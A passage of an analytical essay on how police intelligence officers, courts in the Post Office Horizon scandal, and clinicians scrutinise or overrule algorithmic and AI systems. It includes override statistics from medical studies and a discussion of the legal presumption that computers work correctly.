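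Eventually, the officers largely stopped using CAS. They had the local IT desk build a simpler tool that organised past crime reports without predicting anything. They based their advice on this tool and their own judgement, and presented each recommendation on a single slide without naming its source. The managers often looked at their phones during these presentations, but they usually sent patrols where the officers suggested and never noticed that the officers had replaced the predictions.

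### Was CAS really impossible to explain?

Waardenburg and her co-authors treat the officers' inability to understand CAS as impossible to overcome, but some of the opacity may have been avoidable. CAS used logistic regression, a much simpler technique than a neural network. A standard logistic regression model multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results into a score, and converts that score into a probability. CAS had 47 variables, so finding the three that raised a square's score the most should have been feasible. That list would have answered the officer's question, though it would not have explained why burglars chose that area, and closely related variables can make the weights misleading.

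The data scientists instead said the mathematics was so complex that it "probably extends beyond human reasoning". Campolo and Crawford worry that claims like this leave people with nothing to dispute. But the lack of an explanation made the officers trust CAS less, and they kept disputing its predictions.

Some of their objections were good. They worked out that if a burglar broke in while a family was away from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., CAS appeared to record the burglary at 8 a.m., which made mornings look more dangerous than they were. They also reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not permitted, but a data scientist replied that the place really was a parking area.

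The officers scrutinised their own alternatives much less. Nobody compared their recommendations with CAS's predictions to see which better anticipated crimes. For instance, they deleted burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, even though CAS already took recent burglaries into account. They may therefore have counted the same fact twice and thrown out useful warnings.

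The managers checked neither CAS nor the officers' advice. They found the technology complex and foreign, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." But they also wanted short recommendations they could act on, and had left the job of understanding the data to others. Their behaviour looks more like the routine confidence of Weber's streetcar passengers than awe, although the study was not designed to distinguish the two.

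### The Post Office and Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the Post Office, whose branches in Britain are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 using evidence from Horizon, which turned out not to be working properly. There were only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions from 1999 to 2015 in May 2024.

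Convictions had risen from an average of about eight a year to more than 50. Anyone could have seen this without reading the code, and it should have raised the question of whether the software was at fault. But a new accounting system could also uncover thefts that an older one had missed, so somebody had to examine Horizon to find out which explanation was right.

Unlike AI, Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its engineers could trace an error through the code and transaction records. In Burrell's terms, its opacity came mainly from secrecy rather than scale.

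### How the presumption worked

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record as evidence in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Critics objected that prosecutions might fail on technicalities, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal. The repeal took effect in 2000. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted this change.

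Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If Horizon recorded that £20,000 was missing from a branch, the prosecution could present the figure without proving that the software was reliable. A subpostmaster who said the figure was wrong had to produce some evidence of a fault. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. The accused lacked the access that the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

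A system can be highly reliable overall and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. If 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, they produce 120,000 balances a year. If the software is right 99.95% of the time and creates a serious false shortfall in the remaining one balance in 2,000, there will be 60 false shortfalls a year. If another 40 subpostmasters a year actually steal, 60 of the 100 people under suspicion will be innocent.

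Even a judge who thought Horizon dull and badly designed had to presume that it worked unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Some jurors may have been in awe of computers, but neither the number of convictions nor the wording of the law can show that. It is easier to establish that scrutiny was hindered by lack of access, a rule that favoured the software's owner, and an organisation with money and a reputation to protect. The case therefore shows that scrutiny can fail disastrously without mystery, though mystery may sometimes contribute.

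Parliament has debated restoring the old rule. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025), the UK government asked for views on the presumption. A year later, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the *Victims and Courts Bill* that would have reinstated section 69. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported such a change, arguing in its briefing on the bill (2026) that the change matters even more as evidence from AI reaches the courts.

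The presumption was still law when the House of Lords debated it again on 10 March 2026. Lord Beamish complained of "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" and asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules for civil as well as criminal courts (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). New court rules could change how judges handle computer evidence without abolishing the presumption. In September 2026 the government's web page still listed its consultation as a "closed call for evidence".

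Restoring section 69 would put the burden back on the party with access to the system, but it would work less well for AI than for Horizon. A neural network can run exactly as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer. A court would need to know whether the network was working properly and how often it is wrong in cases like the one being tried.

### How often do doctors overrule AI?

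Clinical studies have measured how often doctors disagree with AI. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), radiologists could use AI when looking for fractures, and their final reading differed from the AI's in 144 of 1,143 cases (12.6%). *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) lists override rates from 14.7% to 22.7% for seven commercial products that detect bleeding in the brain. In 12.2% of cases in *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (2025), doctors preferred a different treatment from the one the software recommended.

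These rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, giving a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 assessments, and they rejected the AI's advice in 104 of these, which is 20.8% of the disagreements but only 8% of all assessments. Professors rejected the advice in 34% of their disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents.

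An override rate also doesn't show whether the doctors were right to disagree, a question two more studies help with. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) compared mammogram readers in Singapore with different levels of experience. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested AI on children with a rare condition that makes their bones brittle, and looked at cases where at least five radiologists disagreed with the tool.

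| Setting | Disagreements with the AI | Professionals right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-ear images, AI's advice rejected | 104 | 33 (32%) |
| Breast scans, junior residents | 838 | 278 (33%) |
| Breast scans, consultants | 319 | 145 (45%) |
| Fractures after an injury | 144 | 68 (47%) |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | 86 | 76 (88%) |

The figure of 68 for fractures after an injury is calculated from the published totals. The AI read 1,075 cases correctly and the radiologists 1,067. In each of the 144 disagreements exactly one of them was right, so the AI was right in 76 and the radiologists in 68. Using the AI was optional, so the radiologists may never have looked at its result in some of the cases where it found a fracture they missed.

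When clinicians disagreed with the AI about middle-ear images, they accepted its advice 79% of the time. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of those cases, so overruling the AI more often would probably have done harm. A high acceptance rate is therefore not enough to show cognitive surrender. But for the children with brittle bones, doctors who deferred to the AI would usually have made a mistake. How often doctors should override the AI depends on how accurate it is for a particular group of patients, and a hospital can learn this only by comparing the AI's results with a reliable diagnosis.

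### Behaviour and beliefs

The override and disagreement figures above record behaviour, but a few of the studies also asked about attitudes. The antibiotic study found that 85.6% of participants were willing to follow the software's advice in routine practice, which is close to how often they agreed with it. The study of brain-bleed products reports how often AI increased radiologists' confidence. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (2026) combined results from 854 patients with a survey of 61 British heart specialists about what they do when AI contradicts their diagnosis. None of these measures captures perceived mystery, so they can't show whether it makes doctors overrule AI more or less often.

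*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) compares how often clinicians overrode a language model's diagnoses at different levels of transparency. They overrode 14.9% of diagnoses in the most transparent group and 49.3% in the middle group. But the model assigned these levels partly according to how much supporting evidence was in the patient's record, so clinicians may have been rejecting weak diagnoses, whatever they thought of the explanations. The figure for the least transparent group is unreliable because the paper gives it as 73.9% but reports 99 overrides in 157 cases, which is 63%.

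### Time, evidence, authority and responsibility

The chest radiologists questioned AI most productively, but they needed time to do it. Lebovitz and colleagues found that AI added work in all three departments, even on simple cases. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in serious doubt, whereas the software gave one for every patient. If a hospital buys AI to save time and then shortens the time allowed for each case, its doctors may not have enough time to question the AI.

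RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes an editorial in which Rajpurkar and Topol argue that doctors and AI should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar says medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles could give radiologists more time for the cases they handle themselves. But if AI handled some cases alone, a hospital would have to check a sample of them, or nobody would notice the AI's mistakes.

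Professionals also need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are questioning. The chest radiologists had detailed scans and the intelligence officers had police records, but the subpostmasters could not get the records that would have helped them most. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical practitioners understand how an AI reaches its recommendations, so they can engage with it critically. Such explanations matter most when other evidence is limited. The chest radiologists managed without them, but an explanation was more useful to a pediatric radiologist who had only a single x-ray.

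Professionals who can overrule one result can't always correct the system. Radiologists could overrule the AI for any patient. The intelligence officers could delete a prediction, but they couldn't make the data scientists investigate a possible fault, so other police stations might keep receiving the same kind of mistake.

Someone also has to be responsible for the final answer. One chest radiologist said AI had not made doctors less careful because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." But responsibility can make people guard against only one kind of error. A breast radiologist said that if an area looked worrying, a doctor could not cancel a biopsy just because the AI classified it as normal. This may be sensible, since missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but it also means that a normal result from the AI had little effect, however accurate it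 was.

In the police, responsibility was easier to avoid. Fest and colleagues (2023) found that police data professionals were aware of public values but played down their own responsibilities. At the station that Waardenburg studied, the data scientists left intelligence officers to interpret the predictions, and the managers acted on advice without knowing where it came from. If a recommendation had sent patrols to the wrong place, a manager would have struggled to tell whether the mistake came from CAS or an officer.

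Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals might question AI more if a regulator required them to explain why they overruled it. Such a rule could easily have the opposite effect, because a busy doctor could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the doctor agreed with the AI, would remove that incentive.
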